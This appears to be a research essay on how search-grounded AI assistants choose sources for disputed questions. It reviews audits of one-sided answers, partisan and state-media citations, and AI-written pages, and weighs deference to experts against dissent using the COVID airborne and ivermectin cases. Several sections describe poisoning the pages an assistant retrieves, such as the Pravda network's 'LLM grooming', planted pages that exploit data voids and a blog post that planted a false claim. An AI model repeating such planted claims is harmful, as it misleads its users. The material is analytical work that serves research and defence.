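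On this evidence, an answer is most likely to follow the model's training when the model starts with a nearly unanimous view or the page crudely contradicts what it learned. It is most likely to follow the sources when they are coherent, when several agree, or when the developer tells the model to answer from them. Developers of search-grounded assistants usually give that instruction, and the sources are often coherent and in agreement because the top pages for a query tend to be fluent and to repeat one another. Sources could therefore matter a lot for answers about the minimum wage, unless the model has already settled on one of the three positions.

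### Debate questions in real products

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited commercial search chatbots and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. They tested the products as they stood on 27 August 2025, using 303 questions, including 168 debate questions based on ProCon.org. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled those in the debate answers as for, against or neutral.

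Four of their eight measures matter most here:

- An answer is **one-sided** if it doesn't contain both a statement for and a statement against.
- It is **overconfident** if it is one-sided and also gets the top score for confidence, 5 out of 5.
- A statement is **unsupported** if it is relevant to the question but no listed source backs it.
- **Citation accuracy** is the share of citations that lead to a page supporting the statement.

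| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

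(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.)

Perplexity's ordinary search was one-sided on more than 83% of debate questions, and over 90% of its answers to them were very confident.

The one-sided figures are hard to interpret because a single opposing statement makes an answer two-sided, so longer answers are more likely to count as two-sided. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements, compared with 35 for its ordinary search, giving them about four times as many chances to include an opposing one. An answer containing only neutral statements also counts as one-sided, which might partly explain the odd result that nearly all of Copilot's answers were one-sided but none was overconfident.

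Many of the questions may also have invited one-sided answers. One asked, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An assistant could accept that premise or spend the whole answer correcting it, and either answer would count as one-sided. In an example from the paper, GPT-5's deep research gave a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of the same question. *Framing the Narrative* found that wording has a large effect, and because the researchers didn't control the sources, the audit can't separate that effect from the effect of the sources.

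The unsupported statements suggest a limit on how much different sources could change an answer. If none of the listed pages supports a statement, it may have come from the model's training, and different pages might not change it. Some of these statements must have come from elsewhere, such as a page the product read but didn't list. The measurement is also rough. The researchers left out about 15% of the web addresses because they couldn't retrieve the text, and GPT-5's judgements of support agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62). The 97.5% rate for Perplexity is therefore doubtful.

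### Do readers correct for the selection?

A one-sided answer would do less harm if readers checked it against other pages, but most don't follow the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 different Google searches made by 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

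Pew's comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused this, because the searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't. Someone who asks a full question may want only a short answer and stop there with or without a summary. Pew also collected the results pages in April, so some users may have seen a different summary or none. But the 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison. The median summary was 67 words long, which leaves little room for three positions on the minimum wage, and very few readers followed the links in summaries to find the rest.

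Citations can increase trust even when people don't open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found in a large randomised experiment that reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that users trusted a chatbot's answer more when it had citations. On a disputed question, five links to one side could therefore make an answer seem better founded without making it more complete. This fits Yang's analysis of user votes, which found no clear effect of the sources' leaning or quality on which answer people preferred.

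The position a summary takes can change readers' opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 participants on four debated health topics. All participants saw the same mock search results. One group also saw an AI summary that emphasised benefits, another saw one that emphasised harms, and a control group saw no summary. Even with the same links available, the summaries shifted attitudes, intended behaviour and support for policies, especially among people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more. The researchers chose the summaries' slant, so the experiment tests only how an answer affects its readers.

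In an earlier experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people asked more one-sided questions with a conversational search tool than with ordinary web search, and even more so when the chatbot agreed with their opinions. The tools are now old, but the finding suggests that some readers add to the skew instead of correcting it.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and also increased the amount of information they had in common. It analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers at *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. Some of them saw an AI answer, which cited up to five articles, above the newspaper's usual search results. Every article came from the *Post*, so the result is only weak evidence about the choice between outlets, and spreading attention over more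 articles doesn't necessarily expose readers to more positions.

### Testing a live assistant

None of these experiments swapped a live assistant's sources to see whether its answer changed. *MillStone* and *Factual Yet One-Sided* controlled the sources but supplied the text themselves. DeepTRACE tested real products but let them find their own pages. DeVerna and colleagues compared models with and without live search but never gave them conflicting sources. It is therefore unknown whether, or how much, the left-leaning citations in Yang's audit changed the answers.

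Outsiders could run part of the test with existing tools. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to a list of domains, so a researcher could ask the same model the same question twice, once limited to sites that mostly publish one position and once to sites that mostly publish another. The assistant would still choose its own queries and pages, so the researcher would have to save each page and label its position. The results would apply to the developer version, which may differ from the ChatGPT app.

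In a second design, researchers would save the pages from a real search and remove some before the model reads them. Removing every page from publishers that block AI crawlers, or from sites below a credibility threshold, would show how those rules affect the final answer. The answer could change abruptly if a single page can reverse it, as in the health insurance example.

Such a test would need many questions. With 210, Yang and colleagues could measure a change in the average score to within about 0.1. That was precise enough to detect the effect of documents chosen to be one-sided, but an ordinary search would probably return a less extreme mix, and its effect could be too small to detect with 210 questions.

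## How do partisan, state-run and planted sites get cited?

The experiments with added documents found that a few one-sided pages can shift an answer if they reach the model. Political groups and governments already publish such pages, often on websites that look like ordinary news outlets, and assistants cite some of them. Audits report very different rates of such citations, mainly because they used different questions.

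### Data voids

Planted pages do best in data voids, where few reliable pages compete with them. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in 2019 as a problem for search engines, and assistants that rely on a search engine have the same problem.

Suppose a campaign publishes 50 misleading pages on each of two subjects. The first subject also has 1,000 reliable pages, and the second has five. If an assistant draws five pages at random, the chance that all five are misleading is about one in five million on the first subject and 61% on the second. A search engine that ranks by quality would make that outcome less likely, but only if reliable pages exist for it to return.

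Narrow questions often lead to data voids because reputable outlets seldom write about a claim that few people have heard, even to deny it. The wording of the question can make this worse, because someone who asks about a false story usually repeats its names and details. Keyword ranking gives rare words the most weight, so the best match may be the site that invented the story. Questions about recent events have the same problem at first, since a false claim can spread before fact-checkers examine it.

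On local questions the shortage may be permanent. About 3,500 American newspapers have closed since 2005, almost 40% of the total, and the number of journalists has fallen by 75%, according to Northwestern University figures that Waldman (2025) quotes in *How to Solve AI’s Community News Problem*. Waldman runs an organisation that campaigns for local news and wants AI companies to help pay for it. A void can also exist for an assistant alone, for example when the only reliable source on a county is a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers.

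Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a harmless demonstration by a journalist who claimed in a single blog post to be a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features repeated the claim as fact within 24 hours, presumably because no other page on the web contradicted it.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some partisan websites, which journalists call "pink slime", look like local newspapers but don't tell readers that groups with political aims pay for them. NewsGuard counts 1,179 of these sites in the United States, including 21 that started in 2026, while the country has 937 daily newspapers left.

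NewsGuard's analysts tested how often chatbots cite such sites and published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026, before the US midterm elections. They based their questions on recent stories from 12 of the sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, according to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Seven chatbots gave 24 answers each, 168 in total. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results by chatbot.

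| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |
| All seven | 48.2% | 81 of 168 |

Only one of the 168 answers labeled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

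With 24 answers per chatbot, each rate has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the differences between chatbots in the middle of the table are too small to rank them reliably.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard notes that the progressive networks published much more during the period, which could explain the gap even if the models have no political preference. The preference for left-leaning outlet names found in earlier experiments is a less likely cause, because some of these sites are only months old and a model may never have learned their politics.

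In Alaska's Senate race, both sides had such sites. American Independent Media, a left-leaning network, owned *The Alaska Independent*, whose web address dates from 30 May 2026. The Republican-aligned group One Nation owned *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, the local newspaper that identified both owners, had to explain that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*. A reader who saw either site named in a chatbot's answer could not have told from its name who paid for the site.

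NewsGuard chose subjects that the partisan sites had already covered, so the 48.2% figure doesn't apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells source labels that would address the problem it found. Microsoft replied that Copilot answers from high-quality search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The other six companies did not respond.

In October, NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Nineteen answers, about half of the total, cited at least one article from a single network of sites styled as local news, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Ten of the sites each promoted one Democrat. The security firm VisionHeight had identified these ten as part of a group of 37, most of which also supported Democrats. NPR couldn't find out who ran them. Several groups it contacted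 denied involvement or didn't reply.

In one of its questions, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann. The ranking may therefore have depended on how much his supporters had published about his plan, which is a poor measure of how much he or his opponents cared.

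An answer that cites the *Beacon* misleads readers by presenting campaign-style material as the work of a local newsroom, even though the stories about McCann's record may well have been accurate. An assistant could cite a candidate's own website without misleading anyone, since readers would recognise it as campaign material.

### State media in foreign-policy answers

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published a larger study in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health, foreign affairs and other subjects. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT or China's CGTN and *Global Times*, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. If all four answered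 the same number of these questions, Claude and Gemini averaged about 22%.

Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, which numbered more than 12,000 according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics helped build the grader, but outsiders can't easily check its decisions. This is a serious weakness in the study's headline result, that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, because bias is partly a matter of judgement and one fault of any kind was enough to fail an answer. The state-media figure is easier to trust, since anyone with a list of outlets can check whether a link leads to RT.

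Citing state media is sometimes reasonable. An answer about the Chinese government's position on Taiwan could cite *Global Times*, for example, as long as it identified the newspaper as Chinese state media. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the study's data. The other three companies didn't comment.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes a comparison with ordinary search, which Forum AI's published figures lack. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and asked six chatbots all 30 questions in mid-July 2026. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and all six chatbots pointed out the false premise.

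Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to those sites, so much of this exposure probably comes from the search results.

The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though the rule for search was lenient. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story, so a page with one accurate link and nine false ones passed. The rule for chatbots was also lenient, because a late caveat could keep an answer from counting as a complete failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that official confirmation was missing.

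AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's overviews debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they addressed.

Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have misled it, but a data void could also explain the pattern, because obscure stories have more state-run coverage and fewer fact-checks. In a working paper, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which supports the data void explanation.

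The failed queries stopped producing an AI summary after NPR shared them with Microsoft. Google said it had already updated some responses, but objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. These fixes apply to questions that journalists had already reported, and new false stories will be worded differently.

### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

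The best-known argument about planted sources concerns Pravda, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and by early 2025 they had published about 3.6 million articles. Researchers who studied them coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda so that language models will absorb and repeat it. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they suggest that this may be the network's purpose.

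NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots popularized the claim that they repeat falsehoods from the Moscow-based Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

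Six weeks later, an academic study got much lower figures. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

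Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. The researchers wrote another five to match very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The last three covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
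| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does. They argue that if Russia had succeeded in grooming the models, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They also argue that Pravda doesn't seem to target obscure subjects, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the story.

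The table is good evidence that data voids matter, but weaker evidence against grooming. Propaganda published in bulk to influence chatbots would also have the most effect on topics that few other sources cover, so both explanations predict more Pravda links on obscure questions. Riddle, a publication about Russia, makes a similar point and considers the two sets of findings compatible. The disagreement is partly about Russia's intentions, which don't matter to a reader whose answer cites a Pravda page.

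The two tests differ more on false claims, at 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters and didn't publish the full set. But the choice of subjects can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been only 13%. The rest must come from differences in the chatbots, the other questions or their phrasing, the coding of answers, or changes that companies made after the March report.

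Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that debunked a claim, so the objection depends on how it sorted individual answers, which outsiders can't check without the full data.

The academic study's averages combine chatbots that behaved very differently. Copilot gave only a quarter of the answers but nearly all of the Pravda links, so it must have cited the network in roughly three in ten of its answers. Yet Gemini gave the most answers that supported a false claim, about 14 of 21. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim with caution, but about a third of those presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credibility than it deserves.

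NewsGuard's figures were slightly higher in its next large audit, in August 2025. Ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder reports that, over the same year, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero as the companies added web search. If every response either repeated the false claim, refused to answer or correctly debunked the claim, the share of correct debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%.

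The August rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for the chatbot from Inflection, a smaller AI company. Six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Few English-language outlets would have had reason to cover that claim, let alone check it.

Blocking the Pravda websites would remove only the most visible way their claims reach chatbot answers. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports NewsGuard's argument that the network keeps adding new addresses and that the same claims appear elsewhere. The Decoder says that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and turned to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. This account appears to conflict with the April test, in which Copilot was still the main source of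 Pravda links.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as references. Wikipedia is among the sites assistants cite most, so a Pravda claim could also reach an answer through a Wikipedia article, with only that article cited.

In an informal retest by an academic in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot correctly dismissed two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). This is weak evidence of improvement, because one of the two claims was that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, and the question about it had already drawn no Pravda links in April, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

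### Pages written by AI

Planted sites now cost less to run because language models can write their articles. But businesses, hobbyists and established publishers use the same tools, so an AI-written page isn't necessarily propaganda or even wrong.

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how often assistants cite AI-written pages. The researchers submitted 712 real user questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 3,056 of those (16%).

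The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems to be a share of all the pages it cited, including pages the researchers couldn't read. If ChatGPT had the average share of unreadable pages, its rate among readable pages would be about 10%.

Before relying on Pangram, the researchers tested it on 200 human texts and 200 texts they had generated with recent models, and it labelled them all correctly. They then tried it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If AI wrote all of those articles, Pangram missed 31.4% of them. If it misses the same proportion everywhere, the true share of AI-written pages is about 23% (16% divided by 0.686). False alarms are a smaller concern, because even after a perfect result on 200 human texts, the false alarm rate could be up to 1.5%,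 which would lower the 16% by little more than a percentage point.

However, the human texts in that test dated from before 2022, so none had been polished with ChatGPT. Some of the flagged pages came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research, where scientists may have done the research themselves and used AI only to improve the English. The study didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate. The researchers checked 200 of them for disclosures of AI use and found none, so readers couldn't have learned from those pages whether AI was involved.

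A blocklist would do little about AI-written pages because they are spread across so many websites. Most websites with any pages flagged as AI-written had just one, and the 35 with the most accounted for only a quarter of all flagged pages. Those 35 included Reddit and PubMed Central, which few developers would want to block.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with articles written by its Grok model, is easier to identify. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The citations appeared in answers about obscure subjects, such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force, but not about subjects where Grokipedia's errors were already well known. That is too few questions to estimate a rate, but the pattern is what one would expect from data voids.

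### Why other audits find few poor sources

Yang's audit measured something different, which may explain why these results seem to contradict its finding that about 90% or more of the rated news citations from each company went to high-quality outlets.

| Audit | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Based on partisan sites' stories | Answers citing such a site | 48.2% |
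| Forum AI, May 2026 | Foreign policy | Answers citing state-controlled media | 35% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026 | Users' own, on three subjects | Readable cited pages flagged as AI-written | 16% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Based on Kremlin-linked claims | Answers citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Yang, spring 2025 | Users' own, on any subject | Rated news citations to outlets below high quality | 4–10% |

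Two of the rates count links or pages, and the other three count answers. An answer with 14 good links and one bad one adds little to a rate of bad links, but it counts fully in a rate of answers with any bad link. Suppose 5% of an assistant's links lead to poor sites. If it cites two pages per answer, about as many as OpenAI's models did in Yang's data, roughly 10% of its answers will contain a poor link. If it cites 15, as ChatGPT did in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 54% will. Poor links probably cluster on certain topics, which would lower that figure. Even so, an assistant that starts citing more pages can expose more of its users to poor sites even if its share of poor links stays the same.

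The choice of questions matters at least as much. Yang used whatever people asked, while NewsGuard asked only about subjects that the partisan sites had covered. If such subjects made up 2% of all questions, and chatbots never cited those sites otherwise, a rate of 48.2% on those subjects would be about 1% overall. Both figures could be correct, but the higher one is more relevant to a voter in Alaska who asks about the Senate race.

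The definition of a poor source also varies. States United, an American organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting and candidates in six states in late 2025 and early 2026. It judged them by whether they sent voters to the state's official election website. ChatGPT mentioned that site in 39.4% of answers and Google's AI in 55.6%. Wikipedia received more than 12% of the links in 2026. A credibility rating would not count a Wikipedia link as a failure, but the official page is clearly better for someone who needs a registration deadline.

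Credibility ratings can also miss planted sites. Yang's quality figures include only rated news outlets, and a new site has no rating until someone notices it. Such an audit would probably have missed *The Alaska Independent* for at least the first months of the campaign.

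## How can an assistant choose sources for a disputed factual question?

A list of approved websites would have kept the Pravda network and *The Alaska Independent* out of chatbots' answers. It would also have kept out every minority view that appeared only on unlisted sites, and some minority views turn out to be right. An open search lets in both those views and the fabrications, so making the filter stricter or looser mostly exchanges one error for the other.

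### A vetted archive and the open web

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared a strict rule for choosing sources with a loose one in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They worked with Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland website about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming membership talks. A system built on Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

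The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the archive answers. But the reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly because they thought it untrustworthy. When the archive had nothing on a subject, the system usually reported this.

When the archive covered a question, the reviewers found its answers about as accurate as the web answers and more often nearly ready to publish (87% against 72%). The archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a current archive would have answered more questions. The 48.5% therefore probably overstates how much coverage an assistant loses by using only vetted sources.

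The objections also show that a source's quality is hard to separate from its position. The reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to a broadcaster that openly opposes the EU. They may well have been right about its reliability, but one side of a referendum also makes its case through outlets like that. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people could see the reviewers as pro-EU. Most flags were also one person's opinion, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

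### Deference, dissent and false balance

The main argument for relying on expert bodies is that they are more likely to be right. A health agency has read far more of the evidence than an assistant can find in five pages, and it has to defend its conclusions in public. If such bodies are right about 95 of 100 disputed claims, an assistant that always repeats them will also be right about 95. An assistant that sometimes sides with dissenters will do better only if the expert bodies are wrong in more than half of the cases where it does so.

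An assistant that endorses the official answer on this basis can still report the dissent, so that readers know there is a dispute and can look at the dissenters' evidence. It also has reasons not to rely on official pages alone. Expert bodies can be slow to update, and they may repeat one another. They often write for a practical purpose, such as deciding which masks a hospital needs, rather than to estimate what is true.

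Reporting every dissent also has drawbacks. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on viewpoints in text, describes diversity as valuable when it reflects the range of informed views, but a problem when a system treats fringe or harmful positions as just another point on a spectrum. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts took each side of economic questions. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts agreed from questions on which they were split.

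An assistant needs a test for which dissenting views to include. Sorensen and colleagues would include any view that a significant part of the population holds, but that test is too broad for a factual question, since many people can believe something for which there is no evidence.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty that more evidence would reduce from differences of opinion that would remain. They argue that when people ask what small business owners think of a tax, the system should preserve the spread of opinion. But the question of whether a minimum wage reduces employment has an answer, even if economists haven't agreed on it, so the assistant should give each position space based on its evidence, not the number of people who hold it.

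### How COVID-19 spreads, as of spring 2020

Suppose someone had asked a search-grounded assistant in April 2020 whether COVID-19 spreads through the air, and the assistant could read only health authorities' websites.

It would have found a World Health Organization (WHO) brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). The 27 March version described spread through respiratory droplets and contact. Two days later, WHO revised it to say that the virus spread "primarily" through those routes, and noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. WHO accepted that the virus might become airborne during certain hospital procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube. Its social media post of 28 March was much blunter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne."

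The authorities already disagreed about what hospital staff should wear. According to the same WHO brief, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, while WHO, Australia, Canada and the UK recommended them only for the risky procedures. The assistant would therefore have found both positions, but probably only one view of how the virus usually spread.

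Other scientists disagreed about the spread itself. UN News reported in *WHO to issue new brief on airborne transmission* (2020) that a group of them first wrote to WHO on 1 April. On 23 April, the paper *Airborne Transmission Route of COVID-19* argued that small particles could plausibly carry the virus up to 10 metres indoors. In June, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) called airborne spread dominant in *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19*.

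Their evidence was indirect. The April paper relied on laboratory tests in which the virus stayed infectious in the air for hours, and on traces of its genetic material in the air of Wuhan hospitals. WHO had already answered both points in March, noting that the laboratory machine did not reproduce a human cough and that genetic material in the air doesn't prove that the virus there can infect anyone. Zhang and colleagues inferred the route of transmission from how case numbers changed after measures such as mask mandates, which is weak evidence because other things changed at the same time.

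WHO changed its wording after an open letter from hundreds of scientists. Its new brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), appeared on 9 July, 99 days after the group first approached WHO. In it, WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but still considered droplets and close contact the main route. By November, the Canadian, Belgian and Swiss governments had acknowledged airborne transmission, according to *Preventing Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Hospitals and Nursing Homes*. WHO's public page on transmission didn't clearly use the word "airborne" for everyday spread until December 2021. *The Impact of Heating, Ventilation, and Air-Conditioning Design Features*, a December 2022 review, reports that public health advice treats the airborne route as important.

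An open search would not have given a clear answer in 2020 either. In August, *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators* argued that the virus did not spread through the air "to any significant extent", noting that each infected person passed it to two or three others, compared with 12 to 18 for measles. In December, *Transmission of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 through asymptomatic carriers* still called the field evidence for airborne spread only suggestive, because the hospital studies it cited had not tried to grow virus from the air.

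Much would have depended on whether the allowlist included PubMed. OpenAI's example list for medical questions, described earlier, includes it along with health authorities.

| Date in 2020 | Source | Position on airborne spread | Authorities only | Authorities and PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | WHO | Possible in certain hospital procedures | Included | Included |
| 23 April | *Airborne Transmission Route of COVID-19* | Plausible up to 10 metres indoors | Excluded | Included |
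| 11 June | Zhang and colleagues | The dominant route | Excluded | Included |
| 9 July | WHO | Can't be ruled out in crowded rooms | Included | Included |
| August | *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators* | Not significant | Excluded | Included |

### Ivermectin

A PubMed search would also have returned papers supporting ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. In a 2021 analysis in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, Bryant and colleagues pooled earlier trials and concluded that the drug could greatly reduce deaths. One of those trials was reported in an Egyptian preprint, which its host website withdrew in July 2021 after critics found signs of plagiarism and faulty data.

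In March 2021, WHO advised doctors to use ivermectin for COVID-19 only in clinical trials, because the evidence on deaths was of very low certainty. Later trials supported that caution. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (Reis et al., 2022) reports a trial in which 1,358 patients in Brazil received either the drug or a placebo. Of those given ivermectin, 14.7% needed hospital treatment or a long emergency visit, compared with 16.3% of those given the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

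The disputes over ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment and over airborne spread of the virus looked alike at the start. In each, qualified people had published a claim in a journal, and WHO had not accepted it because the evidence was weak or indirect. An assistant that relied only on the authorities would have been right about ivermectin but badly out of date on airborne spread for months, while one that believed the dissenters would have been wrong only about ivermectin. Two cases are too few to tell which side is right more often in such disputes.

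Trusting ivermectin was also a riskier mistake than overestimating airborne spread in 2020, because it might have led someone to put off treatment that worked rather than to open windows unnecessarily. An assistant that gave WHO's position, the dissent and the type of evidence behind each would have served readers reasonably well in both cases, even without knowing who was right.

### Choosing pages that differ

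An assistant can report a dissent only if it retrieves one. The standard way to add variety to search results is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998. The program chooses pages one at a time and gives each remaining page the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity

The method measures each candidate page's similarity to the closest page already chosen. The setting λ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value gives relevance more weight.

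Suppose the program has already chosen an article arguing that minimum wages cost jobs. With λ at 0.5, three invented candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Position | Relevance | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reprint of the article | Same | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| A rebuttal in the same terms | Opposite | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.025 |
| A report on restaurants replacing staff with machines | Same | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

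The program correctly avoids the reprint but then picks the report on restaurants, which supports the same side. The rebuttal scores lower because it repeats the article's vocabulary. Agrawal and colleagues make the same criticism of the formula. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because above about 0.81 even the reprint scores higher than the report on restaurants.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the two collections to which they had added the most one-sided documents. The table gives the average stance of Claude's answers on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

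| How the program chose the five documents | Tilted "for" | Tilted "against" |
|---|---|---|
| The five most relevant | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| At random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |

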